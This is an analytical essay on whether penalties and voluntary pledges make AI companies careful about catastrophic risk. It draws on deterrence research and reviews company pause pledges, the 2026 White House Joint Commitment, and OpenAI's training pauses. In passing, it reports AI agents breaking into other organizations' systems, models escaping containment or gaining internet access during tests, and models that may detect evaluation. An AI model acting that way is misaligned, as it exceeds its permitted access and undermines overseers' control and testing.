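In each of these industries, self-regulation depended on outsiders who could penalize companies for ignoring it. Chemical makers had insurers and workplace inspectors, and nuclear operators had the NRC. Even NASA's promise of confidentiality is valuable to pilots mainly because the FAA can punish them. None of these cases shows an industry controlling a catastrophic risk without legal backing. The FAA also regulated Boeing, but it relied on the company for much of its information.

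Like nuclear operators, AI companies are few, but they compete much more fiercely. An INPO inspector from another power company didn't threaten a plant's business, but a Google engineer who spent two weeks inside OpenAI could learn secrets worth billions of dollars. An AI version of INPO would probably need inspectors who didn't work for a competitor.

It would also need something to measure. Reactor operators can count emergency shutdowns, and chemical companies can measure what their plants release. AI developers have no agreed definition of a near miss, and a model that behaves well in a test may have detected that it was being tested. Without such measures, even honest inspectors could end up checking that a company has a plan without knowing whether it works, as the early Responsible Care teams did.

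It is unclear whether an accident at one AI company would hurt the others. If an escaped model caused a blackout, the public might blame AI in general, as it blamed the whole chemical industry after Bhopal. It might equally blame one careless company and switch to another company's chatbot, as airlines could switch from Boeing to Airbus. Dario Amodei has urged every AI company to treat the attack by OpenAI's agents as its own failure, and so to act as if one company's accident would hurt them all. Ben Gil Friedman proposes a liability scheme that would make companies share the consequences by law.

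The older industries also learned from failures they survived. Responsible Care followed Bhopal, INPO followed Three Mile Island, and NASA's reporting system followed the crash in Virginia. Waiting for AI's equivalent of Bhopal would be reckless, so the best hope is to learn from an alarming failure that kills nobody, as at Three Mile Island. The attack on Hugging Face may have been such a failure. Power companies founded INPO within nine months of Three Mile Island, when a regulator could already close any plant that ignored INPO. The AI companies now discussing a standards body face no American regulator with comparable power.

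## Whether penalties change what companies do next

A long run of unpunished harms is a reason to expect less care only if penalties change how companies behave. Economists have tested this mostly on workplace safety and pollution, where American regulators record companies' behavior before and after enforcement actions.

### Inspections chosen at random

Regulators tend to inspect workplaces that already worry them, so simply comparing inspected workplaces with others can make inspections look useless or even harmful. In California, however, inspectors chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar, uninspected ones. After an inspection, injuries fell by about 9.5% and their cost fell by 26%, relative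 to the comparison group. There was no detectable loss of sales or jobs at the inspected companies.

The researchers did not have the list from which the inspectors had drawn names, so they built their own comparison group by matching workplaces by industry, region and other features. For that reason, the US Department of Labor rated the evidence "moderate" in an appraisal published under the same title as the study.

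The same economists later studied a federal program with a proper lottery. It covered 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010, most of them factories, warehouses and nursing homes with two to four times the usual injury rate. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work, reports a much smaller effect. Workplaces the lottery picked had 3% fewer serious injuries over four years, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

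The 3% estimate is probably too low, because inspectors visited only about 80% of the workplaces picked and also visited 24% of the others within three years. Dividing 3% by the 56-point difference gives roughly 5%, though this correction is crude because many of the extra visits came later. Inspections may still be worth the money. Each one cost OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, about $3,400 and prevented about 0.8 serious injuries, or about $4,250 per injury avoided.

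An inspector may fine a company, but may also point out a missing guard rail that the manager is happy to install. Neither study separates the effect of penalties from the effect of pointing out hazards.

### Fining one mill to clean up another

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, followed 217 large American pulp and paper mills, which had to report each month how much waste they put into rivers. In the year after a regulator fined one mill, the chance of a violation fell by about two-thirds across the state. Other mills improved almost as much as the fined mill.

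The fines were small and rare. Regulators imposed 24 in nine years, averaging $48,000, while the mills committed 423 violations. Shimshack and Ward argue that managers did not know how likely a fine was and raised their estimate when they saw a neighbouring mill pay one. This fits the pessimists' account of how managers estimate penalties, including the point that a single fine can undo the effect of many unpunished harms.

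Whether a fine was imposed seems to have mattered more than its size. Shimshack and Ward's estimates imply that doubling a fine would reduce violations by only about 7%. But formal notices and orders that cost a mill nothing had no detectable effect, even on the mill that received them. If AI companies respond in the same way, the letters and requests for information they have received so far will change little until one of the companies has to pay a penalty.

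The effect also wore off. In the second year after a fine, violations were only about 27% lower, and that figure could be due to chance. A regulator that wanted companies to stay careful would therefore have to keep fining some of them.

Two dozen fines is a small sample, and a state that starts fining mills may also be getting tougher in other ways. The mills also measured their own pollution, so a manager who feared a fine could have falsified the figures instead of cleaning up. Shimshack and Ward tested for this by checking whether mills reported more violations when an inspector was present, and found no clear sign that they did.

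*When and Why Do Plants Comply?* (Gray and Shadbegian, 2005) found that in the 1980s, paper mills owned by larger firms responded less to inspections than other mills did, but more to other enforcement actions. Inspections might therefore achieve less at companies the size of Google or Meta than they did at the workplaces in California.

### Bad publicity

Matthew Johnson, one of the economists who studied the inspections, asked whether publicity could deter companies that had not been caught. From 2009, OSHA's regional offices issued a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection reached a threshold of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. A company fined $39,000 is probably much like one fined $41,000, but where the threshold was $40,000, only the second was likely to appear in the local newspaper. OSHA did not announce the threshold, so employers had no reason to negotiate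 their penalties below it.

*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this rule to compare outcomes at nearby workplaces. After a press release about one workplace, others in the same industry within about three miles had 73% fewer violations, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). They also had fewer injuries. The effect weakened with distance, but Johnson's 2022 slides on the study show some improvement up to 50 kilometres away.

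Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. In a 2017 draft of the paper, he put the number at "at least 40", so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

In areas with strong unions, employers improved substantially after a press release, even if their own workers did not belong to a union, but in areas with weak unions they did not improve at all. Johnson concludes that employers were trying to avoid costly responses from workers, such as demands for higher pay or safer conditions.

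AI companies get a lot of bad publicity, but the people their products hurt rarely have the bargaining power that workers had in Johnson's study. A teenager who uses a chatbot, for example, can't go on strike. Engineers have more bargaining power, but they would have to use it to protect strangers, while the workers in the study were protecting themselves.

### The average result is weaker

These are some of the best studies of the question, but they make penalties in general look more effective than they are. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 265 studies of how laws, inspections and punishments affect corporate offending. The review divided the results into 40 groups by the kind of measure, whom it affected and how researchers studied it, and had enough data to calculate an average effect for 19 of them.

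Most of the averages pointed towards deterrence but were small enough to be due to chance, and in some groups offending increased. New or stricter laws had a modest deterrent effect on companies, but only in studies that compared different companies at one time. Punishments also tended to deter, but few of the results were clear. Simpson and colleagues found larger effects in older studies and in those with weaker designs, which suggests that some of the apparent deterrence came from poor methods.

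*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a later version of the review, narrowed the evidence to 58 studies. It reported that regulatory policy, which includes inspections, was the only single measure that deterred companies, though not consistently. Combinations of measures did deter them consistently. That gives some support to using inspections and fines together, but 3ie, which grades research reviews, has only "low" confidence in this version, compared with "high" confidence in Simpson and colleagues' earlier one.

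Several things could explain why the reviews find a weak average effect when some individual studies find strong ones. The reviews combine offences as different as price-fixing and water pollution, and a penalty that deters one may not deter the other. Many studies also look only at the punished company. Shimshack and Ward point out that all earlier research on pollution enforcement at individual plants had this limitation and would have missed most of the effect they found. The best-known studies may also be well known partly because their results were striking, so it would be unwise to assume that an ordinary fine cuts violations by two-thirds.

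### When companies keep their promises

A safety framework is a promise, so the closest parallel may be research on companies that promised to police themselves. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act. Plants were more likely to keep such a promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. Plants that promised without an explicit threat of punishment were also more likely to follow through, perhaps because a company that promises under threat mainly wants the regulator to leave it alone.

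The case for outside pressure is complicated because steady inspection seems to help a company keep its promises, while a threat may lead it to make promises it has little intention of keeping. Several AI companies published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Those deadlines were not threats against a particular company, but they are a reason to check that someone keeps monitoring the companies after they publish.

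Short and Toffel compared plants that had all made the same commitment on environmental compliance, and found that those with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to follow through. Because the plants had made the same commitment, this is better evidence for the pessimists than any list of broken promises. But it covers only one kind of harm, since the earlier violations also concerned environmental rules. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

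### A harm larger than the company

A paper mill can easily pay a $48,000 fine, but a company that caused a catastrophe could not pay for the damage, which limits how much a penalty can deter it. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gave the standard account of this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). He observes that someone who owns $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one, because either would take everything.

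In his model, a company spends *x* on care, *p(x)* is the chance of an accident at that level of care, *L* is the harm an accident would do, and *A* is the value of everything the company owns.

best for society: the *x* that makes *x* + *p(x)* × *L* as small as possible

best for the company: the *x* that makes *x* + *p(x)* × *A* as small as possible

The second line assumes that the company has to pay whenever it causes harm and that it cares only about its average result. If *L* is larger than *A*, the company gains less than society does from each reduction in risk, so it spends too little on reducing it.

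Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing $10 trillion of harm.

expected harm = 1/1,000 × $10 trillion = $10 billion

company's expected loss = 1/1,000 × $100 billion = $100 million

Removing this risk would be worth up to $10 billion, but a company acting only in its own interest would spend at most $100 million. A $1 billion safety measure that halved the risk would prevent $5 billion of expected harm but save the company only $50 million, so the company would lose $950 million by adopting it.

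The gap exists only when the harm exceeds what the company owns, as the table shows by keeping the company and the 1-in-1,000 risk the same.

| Possible harm | Expected harm | Company's expected loss | Share of the harm the company has reason to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 million | $10 million | 100% |
| $100 billion | $100 million | $100 million | 100% |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $100 million | 10% |
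| $10 trillion | $10 billion | $100 million | 1% |

Fear of ruin, which the companies' defenders rely on, gives a company no additional reason for care as the possible harm grows beyond everything the company owns. In Shavell's example, a power company with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because the company can lose only the $100 million. His model leaves out conscience and the possibility that executives might die in the disaster themselves. Anyone who expects a company to take account of damage beyond its assets is relying on motives like these.

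The legal rule also matters. If a company pays only when it has been negligent, it can escape liability by taking reasonable care. Suppose a court would regard a $60 million precaution that halves the risk as reasonable care. The precaution saves the company only $50 million under strict liability, which is less than it costs, but the full $100 million under negligence. Shavell's model therefore counts against Gabriel Weil's preference for strict liability. Negligence loses this advantage if the precaution costs $1 billion, or if the disaster would destroy the company whatever a court decided.

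### Insurance, prison and near misses

Insurance could in principle close the whole gap. If the company had to insure itself for the full $10 trillion, a fair premium would be $10 billion. Halving the risk would then cut the premium by $5 billion, more than the $1 billion cost of the safety measure. The company would never choose to buy this policy, because 99% of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on other people.

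Compulsory insurance works only if the insurer can tell how careful the company is. If it can't, the premium stays the same whatever the company does, and the company no longer has its own assets at risk. In Shavell's model, a fully insured company then takes no care, so the requirement makes matters worse. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, reached a similar conclusion and added that such rules can keep out companies with few assets. Cyber insurers rely on questionnaires, which is not a good sign for AI, where even the developers struggle to measure the danger.

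Insurers could not cover a sum that large either. Weil estimates that a policy could cover at most $10 billion. If it paid out on top of everything the company owned, the expected payment would rise from $100 million to $110 million, still only about 1% of the expected harm.

A court could also hold the people and firms behind the company liable. If the company in the example belonged to a parent worth another $2 trillion, and the law made the parent liable too, the expected loss would rise to $2.1 billion, or 21% of the expected harm. Shavell thinks this reduces risk to the extent that the parent has its own assets at stake and can control what the company does. Parent liability would also give the parent a reason to sell the riskiest work to an owner with fewer assets.

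Making executives pay would add almost nothing, since even a billionaire's fortune is tiny beside $10 trillion. Shavell suggests that prison might deter people who would gamble with their assets alone, because it takes something other than money. There is little direct evidence, and Simpson and colleagues had too little data to estimate how laws affect individual offenders. Shimshack and Ward provide some indirect evidence, since employees risked prison if they falsified a mill's pollution reports, and the reports seem to have been honest. But the prospect of prison for causing a catastrophe might be too remote to influence anyone. The threat would probably work better against executives who hide a dangerous test result, because prosecutors could act before a disaster.

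Penalties for near misses, which Weil favours, could close the gap only if near misses were common. If there were 100 near misses for every $10 trillion catastrophe, each penalty would have to be $100 billion, which would bankrupt the company. If there were 10,000, a penalty of $1 billion would be enough. The example of the paper mills suggests that regular, affordable penalties can work, provided they don't lead companies to hide their near misses.

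The easiest way to close the gap is to penalize companies for failing to take precautions, whether or not anything goes wrong. The fine multiplied by the chance of being caught has to exceed the cost of the precaution, so the fine needed doesn't depend on the size of the catastrophe.

smallest effective fine = cost of the precaution ÷ chance of being caught = $1 billion ÷ 0.5 = $2 billion

A company worth $100 billion can pay that. The EU's largest fine for an AI company with $50 billion in yearly sales would be $1.5 billion, which would deter the company only if the chance of being caught were above two-thirds.

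Shavell sees two limits to this approach. Regulators have to know which precautions to require, and for AI they often don't. And a company that follows every rule pays nothing for the danger that remains, so it may still do too much of a risky activity.

### What past penalties predict

The same calculations show how far a record of impunity should lower expectations. Some disasters, such as an attack by a customer who had misused the company's model, would cost the company nothing unless a court held it liable. If managers have watched most harms go unpunished, they might put the chance of being held liable at 10%.

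expected loss after years of impunity = 1/1,000 × 10% × $100 billion = $10 million

expected loss if liability is certain = 1/1,000 × 100% × $100 billion = $100 million

Impunity has removed nine-tenths of the financial reason for care, so past impunity is a good reason to expect less care. That applies even to a company with a clean record, because managers also learn from what happens to other companies. But even a company that had paid for every small harm it caused, and was certain to pay for the next, would have a financial reason to spend only $100 million on a risk that warranted $10 billion.

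Penalties for small harms may not make companies more careful about catastrophic risks. The mills that improved after a neighbour's fine had the same regulator and pollution limits as the fined mill, and Johnson measured the effect of publicity on workplaces in the same industry. Meta's settlement over teenagers should make social media companies more careful with teenagers, at least for a while. It gives them much less reason to spend money on containing an AI model during a test, unless a regulator starts to fine companies for failing to do so.

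## What AI companies have done about catastrophic risk so far

AI companies have made many promises about catastrophic risk, and a few have given something up to reduce it. Four tests help to show how much voluntary restraint an episode involved:

- It cost the company something, such as sales, training time or its lead over rivals.
- It came before the danger had hurt anyone.
- No government had demanded it.
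- It held when rivals moved ahead.

An action can fail these tests and still make people safer. A company that halts training after an accident may well prevent another one. But a company that acts only after an accident might mainly be worried about lawsuits, and one that acts because officials asked might do nothing once they stop asking. Timing matters most for catastrophic risk, because the first accident could be the catastrophe.

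### Promises to the White House in 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight commitments to President Biden's White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The commitments included testing their models for dangerous abilities, sharing what they learned about risks, and protecting the models' weights from theft. The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulations covered "substantially the same issues", according to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023).

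In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They gave a company a point for each indicator that its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had met, and ignored leaks and news reports.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of 30 points), and Apple lowest, with 13% (about four points), though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body. In the chemical industry, by contrast, companies that polluted more were more likely to join the industry's safety program. The two findings are hard to compare directly, because emissions measure results and these scores mostly measure what companies published.

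The companies did worst at protecting model weights. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the company's safeguards. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence of good computer security, a program to detect disloyal insiders, and limits on which employees had access. Each of the 16 companies could earn one point for each of these three indicators, and together they earned about eight of the 48 possible points, an average of 17%. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, earned none.

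A zero means only that a company published no evidence. It may have had a good reason, since describing its defenses could help a thief. Some of the 16 companies also barely develop models of their own. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both points, and blame the design of the commitments, which gave nobody the job of checking them. The scores can also be too high, because a company can publish a good description of a practice it follows badly.

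Even a perfect score would be weak evidence of restraint. A company could earn points by supporting AI training for students or helping citizens understand the technology. No indicator covered delaying or canceling a model, because the companies had made no specific promise to do either.

### Pledges to pause

Pause pledges came much closer to restraint. A company making one promised to stop training or releasing a model if it reached a stated level of danger before the safeguards were ready. Four leading companies made some version of this promise between 2023 and early 2025, and all four have since loosened it.

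| Company | Earlier pledge | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safety measures fell behind | 2026: would delay if it believed that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant |
| OpenAI | 2023: only models rated "high" risk or lower after safeguards "can be developed further" | 2025: if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" |
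| Google DeepMind | 2024: would "put on hold further deployment or development", or take other precautions, if safeguards were not ready | 2025: its own adoption of the rules "may depend on" whether other developers adopted similar ones |
| Meta | 2025: would "stop development" of a model whose critical risk it could not reduce | 2026: would keep developing a critical model "only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels" |

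The quotations come from the companies' safety frameworks. Time magazine reported Anthropic's new condition in February 2026, when the company published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Three of the companies gave their rivals' conduct as a reason. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that no one would benefit if Anthropic stopped training while competitors raced ahead. Google DeepMind argued that such precautions protect society only if every relevant developer takes them. OpenAI said that before using its exception it would confirm that the danger had really changed, and that it would then announce the adjustment and still keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. It also kept a rule to halt development of "critical" models until it had adequate safeguards.

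Meta's new clause doesn't mention rivals. It replaces a fixed stopping point with the company's own view of what risk is acceptable.

These companies had rivals when they made the original pledges, although a company that stops alone may leave AI development to less careful ones. Under the new wording, the pledges are weakest when a competitor is pressing ahead. That is when a promise to pause is most valuable, since a company with no competition would lose little by pausing.

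Making pledges depend on rivals also makes them more fragile. Suppose four companies each have an independent 90% chance of keeping an unconditional pledge. If one breaks its promise, the other three are still bound. If every pledge lapses as soon as any company breaks its own, then each pledge survives only if all four companies are faithful:

chance that a conditional pledge holds = 0.9⁴ = 66%

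Each company has become less reliable without becoming less sincere. The actual clauses are looser than this, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind say only that they might change course.

The experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute called the changes a "moving goalpost" that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They wanted Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse the changes. One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His description goes further than the clauses, which allow a company to lower its safeguards but don't commit it to releasing anything.

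Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several of its experts share that concern, so readers can discount the experts' tone. Readers can also compare the old and new frameworks themselves, because the companies published both.

The frameworks have had some effect, though they have not led to a pause. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger protections against theft of the model and against its misuse for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need these protections, and said it was adding them as a precaution. Such protections cost money and sometimes block legitimate questions.

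Governments also had some influence on the frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised several governments that they would publish such policies, and Meta published its first framework nine months later.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, from courts' use of sentencing software to the EU's AI Act. Rost considers the leading companies' voluntary commitments the weakest design, but includes them because they are what governs the most capable systems in practice. He acknowledges that the ratings are his judgment alone.

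### The agreement of September 29, 2026

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed a new set of promises at the White House. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. President Trump signed too.

The signed agreement is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development*. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Constitution" is a nickname from a remark quoted in the headline of CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary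 controls* (2026).

Under the Joint Commitment, each company that trains and deploys the most advanced models should have four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. The controls cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
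2. A separate internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. They accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

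Companies face no penalty for ignoring the agreement. Duball reported that the White House had announced no means of enforcement, and that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Zuckerberg was more modest, telling reporters that "this is a start".

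The first layer directly addresses the problem exposed when OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organizations' systems during tests. An outside auditor could also catch problems that employees are afraid to raise. But none of the four layers commits a company to stop training or delay a release, however alarming the results. An auditor would have nothing to report if weak controls were "operating as intended." Outside certification in the chemical industry had the same weakness and no clear effect on accidents or emissions.

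The board committee will matter more at some companies than at others. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he could remove directors who tried to stop him.

The promises might still gain some legal force. The eight states suing OpenAI base their case partly on a pledge about safety research that they say the company broke. If they win, a company that ignored the Joint Commitment while advertising its safety could face the same kind of claim, though companies might also respond by promising less.

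### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI has twice stopped some of its own training. On August 18, 2026, about a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Axios reported the pause in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026).

The second pause was broader. A research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI described what it had changed:

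- It trains its most advanced models without live access to the internet.
- Its strongest models continually test the barriers that are supposed to contain them.
- After an order to halt, a central system can stop a training job's model from producing output within 35 seconds.
- Staff have to write a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough.
- A model has to pass a review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release.

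These changes deal directly with what went wrong. The pause probably cost OpenAI a lot of money, for example if it delayed the company's next model by the full 11 days and that model would earn $20 billion in its first year.

cost of the delay = 11 ÷ 365 × $20 billion = about $600 million

For a company worth $100 billion, that would be a sensible price for cutting the chance of a ruinous disaster by 0.6 percentage points. The $20 billion figure is made up, and the true cost might be much smaller, since OpenAI could keep selling its existing models and its engineers could do other work.

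OpenAI deserves some credit for the September pause because it began before the White House meeting and before Florida asked a court to halt the company's development. No government is known to have ordered the pause. But that same month, California demanded documents about the July attack, so OpenAI had reason to expect legal trouble if another model escaped.

The August pause is less impressive in hindsight, because another model got online about a month after OpenAI announced the pause. OpenAI may also have had a chance to act before the first attack. Duball cites a New York Times report that the company had ignored employees' security concerns months earlier, while executives pressed for faster testing. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, later reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

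No rival is known to have stopped in response to either pause. Both pauses were also too short to show what OpenAI would do if a competitor used one to overtake it.

### Models that companies held back

Companies have more often limited a release than stopped training. The best-known early case is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news and spam, so it published a small version first and larger ones over the next nine months. By August, two outside researchers had built a similar model. In November, OpenAI released the full version, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The fears look exaggerated now. OpenAI also had no product to sell, so it lost little by waiting.

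Anthropic gave up more in 2022. It trained the first version of Claude that spring, months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. An earlier launch might have given Anthropic the lead that OpenAI gained with ChatGPT. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic explained that it began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

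Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude is probably the best example of voluntary restraint by a leading AI company, and it supports Amodei's claim that Anthropic has given up parts of its commercial lead. But the restraint ended when rivals released their own models. Anthropic reasoned that releasing Claude would no longer speed up the race much. That may be right, but the same reasoning would allow any company to release a dangerous model once another company had released a similar one.

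In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. It gave the model to selected organizations so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic lost some sales but gained publicity and valuable partners, so outsiders can't easily tell how much it sacrificed.

Governments were more involved in later releases, including those of the Anthropic and OpenAI models for which the Trump administration improvised rules that summer. A staged release may protect the public just as well when the government requests it as when the company chooses it. But the episode is evidence of how companies respond to officials, not of what they would do on their own.

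Moonshot, a Chinese company, gave up some of the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%.

gain without the removal = 90.5 − 33 = 57.5 points

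gain after the removal = 81 − 33 = 48 points

Moonshot therefore gave up about a sixth of the improvement. The new model is still far better at hacking than the old one, so the public is less safe from hacking than before, although safer than if Moonshot had done nothing.

Removing the material made particular sense for Moonshot because it planned to publish the model's weights, which it did on November 4. Once the weights are public, a company can't monitor users or withdraw the model, and other people can retrain it, perhaps on the material Moonshot left out. In early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro still led open-weight models on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). That is encouraging because it suggests that a company can leave out some dangerous knowledge and remain competitive.

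### Asking for rules and lobbying against them

A company can also reduce catastrophic risk by supporting a law that would bind its competitors too, which avoids the problem of stopping alone. Company leaders have called for regulation since at least May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told senators that the government should license the most powerful models. A month later, Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials to soften the AI Act, arguing that the EU should not automatically treat general-purpose systems like OpenAI's as high-risk.

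In 2024 AI companies disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported it, even though it would have applied to his company xAI. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a narrower California law that requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

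The AI industry has also put money into elections. Brockman, OpenAI's president, was an early backer of Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes what it regards as excessive regulation of AI. The fund began in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Brockman gave his own money, so his donations are better evidence of his own views than of OpenAI's official policy. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor stronger safeguards.

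A dispute in May 2026 shows that even very light regulation can provoke opposition. Trump was about to sign an order creating a voluntary review of advanced models before release. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), published in Lawfare, reports that the White House canceled the signing ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, after some last-minute calls. Under the draft, a developer could ask whether its model qualified for review, and could give the government and "trusted partners" early access so they could find and fix security flaws. Frazier had previously proposed something similar with Dean Ball.

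Zuckerberg and Musk were among those who spoke to Trump before he dropped the order, according to the newsletter article *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*. This doesn't prove that either asked him to cancel it. But *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the draft allowed up to 90 days for review, while the order Trump signed in June allowed only 30.

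In August the White House presented the resulting framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies, but did not publish it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this. In September ARI (2026), which campaigns for responsible AI policy, sent Trump a coalition letter asking him to release the framework.

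OpenAI published its own plan for federal rules in June, the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology examined the plan provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). She found that its evaluator could not block a dangerous model's deployment, whereas Anthropic's plan would let the government do so. OpenAI had also supported the Illinois bill to limit developers' liability.

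A company can sincerely want regulation and still lobby against a particular bill because it thinks the bill is badly written or that 50 states' rules would be unworkable. But the Future of Life Institute's experts found that the public statements of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from their companies' business conduct and positions on legislation. A useful test of sincerity is whether a company that opposes a bill supports a specific alternative that would constrain its own next model. By that standard, Anthropic's lobbying has been more consistent with its warnings than OpenAI's.

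### Restraint before harm and after it

The table applies the four tests to each episode. "Yes" under government demand means that nobody is known to have demanded the action.

| Episode | Cost the company something? | Came before harm? | Free of government demand? | Held when rivals moved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Little | Yes | No | In part |
| OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, 2019 | Little | Yes | Yes | For nine months |
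| Anthropic's delay of Claude, 2022 | Yes, a possible lead | Yes | Yes | No |
| Original pause pledges, 2023 to 2025 | Not unless triggered | Yes | In part | No |
| Anthropic's extra safeguards, 2025 | Some | Yes | Yes | Yes, so far |
| Limited access to Mythos Preview, 2026 | Some sales | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Staged releases at the US government's request, 2026 | Some sales | Yes | No | Unclear |
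| OpenAI's August pause, 2026 | Two weeks of some training | No | Yes | Barely tested |
| OpenAI's September pause, 2026 | 11 days of its most advanced training | After the July attack | Yes, but under investigation | Barely tested |
| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | The cost of audits | No | No | Too early to tell |
| Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material, 2026 | Some hacking ability | Yes | Yes | Yes, so far |

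Companies have shown some restraint before harm occurred. Anthropic's delay of Claude and Moonshot's choice of training material suggest that companies sometimes give something up without a penalty. But in every such case, the company changed what it released or the safeguards on it. The only companywide halts to training in the table came after OpenAI's agents had attacked someone.

That difference matters because delaying a release protects the public only from dangers that begin with release, such as criminals misusing the model. It would not help if a model escaped during training or testing, as OpenAI's agents did. To prevent such an escape, a company might have to stop building a valuable model that still seems to be working well, and there is no clear public example of a leading company doing so.

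Restraint after harm is also weaker evidence of good character, because even a careless company has reason to pause when lawyers and reporters are watching. Suppose that 90% of careful companies and 70% of careless ones would pause after a notorious accident. If we start with a 50% chance that a company is careful, seeing it pause raises that chance to only 56%. If instead 30% of careful companies and 5% of careless ones would pause at an early warning, before anyone was hurt, seeing such a pause would raise the chance from 50% to 86%. These percentages are invented, but the difference between the two cases is realistic, because fear of blame is a much less likely reason for an early pause.

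OpenAI's September pause falls between these two cases. It followed the Hugging Face attack, but it was also an early response to a new escape, and the company made lasting changes. If OpenAI pauses again at the next warning, when nobody is suing and a rival is about to release a better model, that will be much stronger evidence of self-restraint than anything it has done so far.

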